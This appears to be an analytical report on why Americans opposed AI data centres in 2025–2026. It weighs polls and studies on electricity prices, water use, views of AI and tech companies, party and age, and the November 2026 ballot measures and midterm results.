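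Respondents ranked electricity above jobs when asked about the main drawback of building data centres, not about AI in general. A translator who expects AI to take her work may not think that a nearby data centre makes this more likely. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the effects of AI, 58% expected it to be bad for jobs and 38% for household utility costs. Even in Politico's poll, people aged 18 to 24 named job losses more often than electricity prices.

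### What data centres do to bills and water

Evidence that data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Plautz and Marshall report that American electricity prices rose by 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation, but extreme weather and repairs to old infrastructure also contributed. A report co-written by the energy consultant Matthew DeCourcey found that data centres hadn't yet raised prices nationally. But there is evidence linking them to higher prices on PJM, a grid that serves parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic, so whether residents are right to blame data centres for their bills may depend on where they live.

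Past prices may also be a poor guide to future ones. Data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and could use 12% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Households are less likely to pay for that growth if regulators make technology companies cover the cost of new power lines and plants.

Fortune also reports that data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. That is around 50 gallons a year for each American, or a gallon a week. This is a small amount nationally, but residents of a dry town still have reason to worry if one large site draws on their water supply.

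### How many projects opponents have stopped

Estimates of what opponents of data centers have achieved differ widely. Plautz and Marshall cite a research firm that counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed in a single quarter of 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments. Those three total 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online by 2027.

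Both could be roughly right. The dollar figure includes delays, and a delayed project may still open. A ban also has no effect on construction in a town where nobody planned to build. But some large projects have failed. The Spokesman-Review describes a plan for as many as 37 data centres beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, which could not proceed after the county stopped defending the necessary zoning changes in court.

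*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, February 2026) argued that old power grids and slow connections to them were a far greater risk to construction than community opposition. That may still be true, but the paper came out before most of the recent rise in opposition. By August, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, and statewide pauses matter much more than a ban in one town.

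### What predicts opposition

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) analyses individual answers from 1,000 Americans surveyed in November 2025. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who thought it would raise them. About half of that gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

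That result is less informative than it sounds, because "quality of life" can cover almost any objection. Someone who hates AI, noise or technology billionaires may say a data centre would make life worse. The analysis compared beliefs about a data centre's effects, so it couldn't show how much views about AI mattered.

Other evidence suggests that views about AI matter a good deal to opposition to data centres. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge data centres by what they think of the AI industry. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) similarly finds much more opposition among people who think AI is bad for society.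 These people are also more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap is far wider for data centres, so general pessimism doesn't explain all of their opposition.

The AI Policy Institute's poll supports this. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose a ban. Only 38% did when the centre's AI systems would have to meet safety, security and transparency rules and workers would get protections such as retraining. These rules and protections would not directly lower anyone's electricity bill. The institute overstates support when it says that over 70% in both parties accept a local data centre with such rules. That figure seems to come from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules. When voters could reject the data centre altogether, 47% accepted it with the rules.

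People may oppose a data centre because of AI but talk about water, which is easier to raise at a planning meeting. They may also sincerely object to both. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), close to 80% of opponents said that all five listed factors, from the environment to AI development, had influenced them. Seb Wride of Public First, quoted by ITIF (2026), sees the fight over data centres as part of "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI".

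But general views of AI can't easily explain why opposition grew in the spring of 2026, since Annenberg found those views hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were also much less likely than non-users to expect harm to the country (29% against 54%), yet almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%). Perhaps people who were already uneasy about AI learned from the news or their neighbours that they could do something about it locally, but none of the surveys tested this.

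Fear for one's own job is a weaker candidate. Annenberg's first survey allows a rough comparison by age.

| Age | Worried about losing job or hours to AI | Expect AI to be bad for utility costs | Expect AI to be bad for the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 58% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 43% | 47% | 52% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 31% | 36% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 25% | 32% | 41% |

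Opposition falls with age, as do worries about utility costs and about the country. Worry about jobs instead peaks between 30 and 49. Four in ten people over 65 opposed a data centre, though most people that age have no job to lose. With only four age groups, the table can't separate concern about bills from dislike of AI, because young adults were more pessimistic about both.

### Money, distance and party

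The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, enough to cover an extra $50 a month for more than 16 years, and 22% said it would take more than $1 million. People had good reason to name a high price, since they lost nothing by doing so. Still, the answers suggest that many objections are about more than bills, because a modest payment should win over someone who objects only to those.

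The price also rose with income, from a median of $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 to $50,000 in those earning more than $150,000. The lower price doesn't show that poorer people object less, because $10,000 is worth more to them. It therefore doesn't rule out a scarcity explanation, which might predict that poorer people would be the hardest to win over because a higher bill hurts them most. To test that explanation, researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes who do and don't feel short of money.

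People seem to oppose data centres even when they don't live near one. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre. But few Americans of any opinion may live near one, so this figure doesn't show that neighbours are unusually tolerant. Politico's January poll offers a more useful comparison. It found 53% support for a new data centre among people within a mile of an existing one and 31% among those at least 20 miles away. Companies may choose places that welcome them, though, and familiarity hasn't kept support high in Virginia. The share of voters there who were comfortable with a new data centre in their community was 69% in 2023 and had fallen sharply by 2026.

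Party loyalty affects how strongly people object. In January, 49% of Kamala Harris voters supported building more data centres across the country, but only 28% did when Politico described this as a push by Donald Trump to develop AI. The second question mentioned both Trump and AI, so it can't show which of them lowered support. By July, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). But Annenberg found majorities against local data centres in both parties, so dislike of Trump can't be the main reason for all of the opposition.

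Distrust of technology companies may matter more than fear of AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), connects voters' frustration with years of distrust of social media firms. This would explain why heavy users of AI object too, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still not want its maker operating nearby. It is only an interpretation, though, and a survey would have to measure both distrust and fear of AI in the same people to separate their effects.

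### Whether warnings about extinction change policy views

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

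This is good evidence against the idea that a short warning distracts people, though years of coverage might have a different effect. It doesn't show that greater concern leads to support for a pause.

People who see more risk in AI tend to favour restricting it. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research linking perceived risk with support for slowing AI development. This link doesn't establish that perceived risk causes the support, and in experiments neither their stories about autonomous AI nor forecasts of automation changed support for policies. But they also cite an older study in which reading about autonomous robots increased people's support for halting robotics research, so a warning may sometimes change policy views.

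The two kinds of evidence are compatible. People who already distrust technology may both see more danger and want more rules, in which case raising the perceived danger slightly wouldn't change their politics. Support for regulation is also so high that few people remain to be persuaded by a warning. Fewer people take actions that require more effort, such as writing to a politician, so a study of those actions could find a larger increase.

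### Protests and refusing to use AI

Annenberg's August report mentions protesters rallying against data centres in dozens of states. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) covers a rally in Philadelphia that month, where a woman held a sign reading "Dump Big Tech", evidently objecting to more than water use. But rallies can spread to many states and still involve only a tiny fraction of the people who tell pollsters they are opposed.

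Annenberg also found a possible sign that some people are turning away from AI. Between its two surveys, the share who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The largest rise in non-use was among people aged 65 and over, from 25% to 34%, so summer school holidays probably don't fully explain the change. Annenberg didn't ask why people had stopped. Some may have lost interest, and others may not realise that a search engine or a phone uses AI.

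Most opponents of data centres haven't given up AI. Even among people who use it many times a month or more, 60% opposed a data centre in their area. They may not see a contradiction, because the computers that answer their questions can be in another state.

### The November 2026 elections

Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of data centres and other projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

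The measures varied in strength. At least six places banned data center construction outright, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Elsewhere, voters only advised officials to act.

These contests weren't a random sample, since campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where people are already angry. But the result fits the national polls. If only people with an opinion had voted, Annenberg's summer figures would imply that about 81% voted against local data centres (61/75). Opponents could expect to win in most places, including many where nobody has organised a campaign.

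It is much less clear that AI affected votes for Congress. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a Newsweek event that just 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest of any option. An NBC exit poll seems to conflict with that figure, with 56% calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026).

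Buchanan's figure probably comes from making voters choose among issues, whereas NBC's voters could call several issues major, which would explain the difference. Someone who voted mainly because of prices could also name data centres as a major factor, especially if she blamed them for her electricity bill. Earlier polls showed the same gap between concern and priority. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is consistent with both results, reporting that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

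Democrats with hard-line positions against data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that political groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But Democrats also won control of Congress, so the new governors may have benefited from a national swing that had little to do with AI.

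Candidates' changes of position don't settle the question either. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. A local ballot measure let many of them oppose data centres without abandoning their party.

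Researchers could learn more by comparing counties where a company had proposed a data centre with similar counties where none had. If anger over data centres affected the results, Democrats who opposed them should have gained more ground since the previous election in the counties with a proposal.
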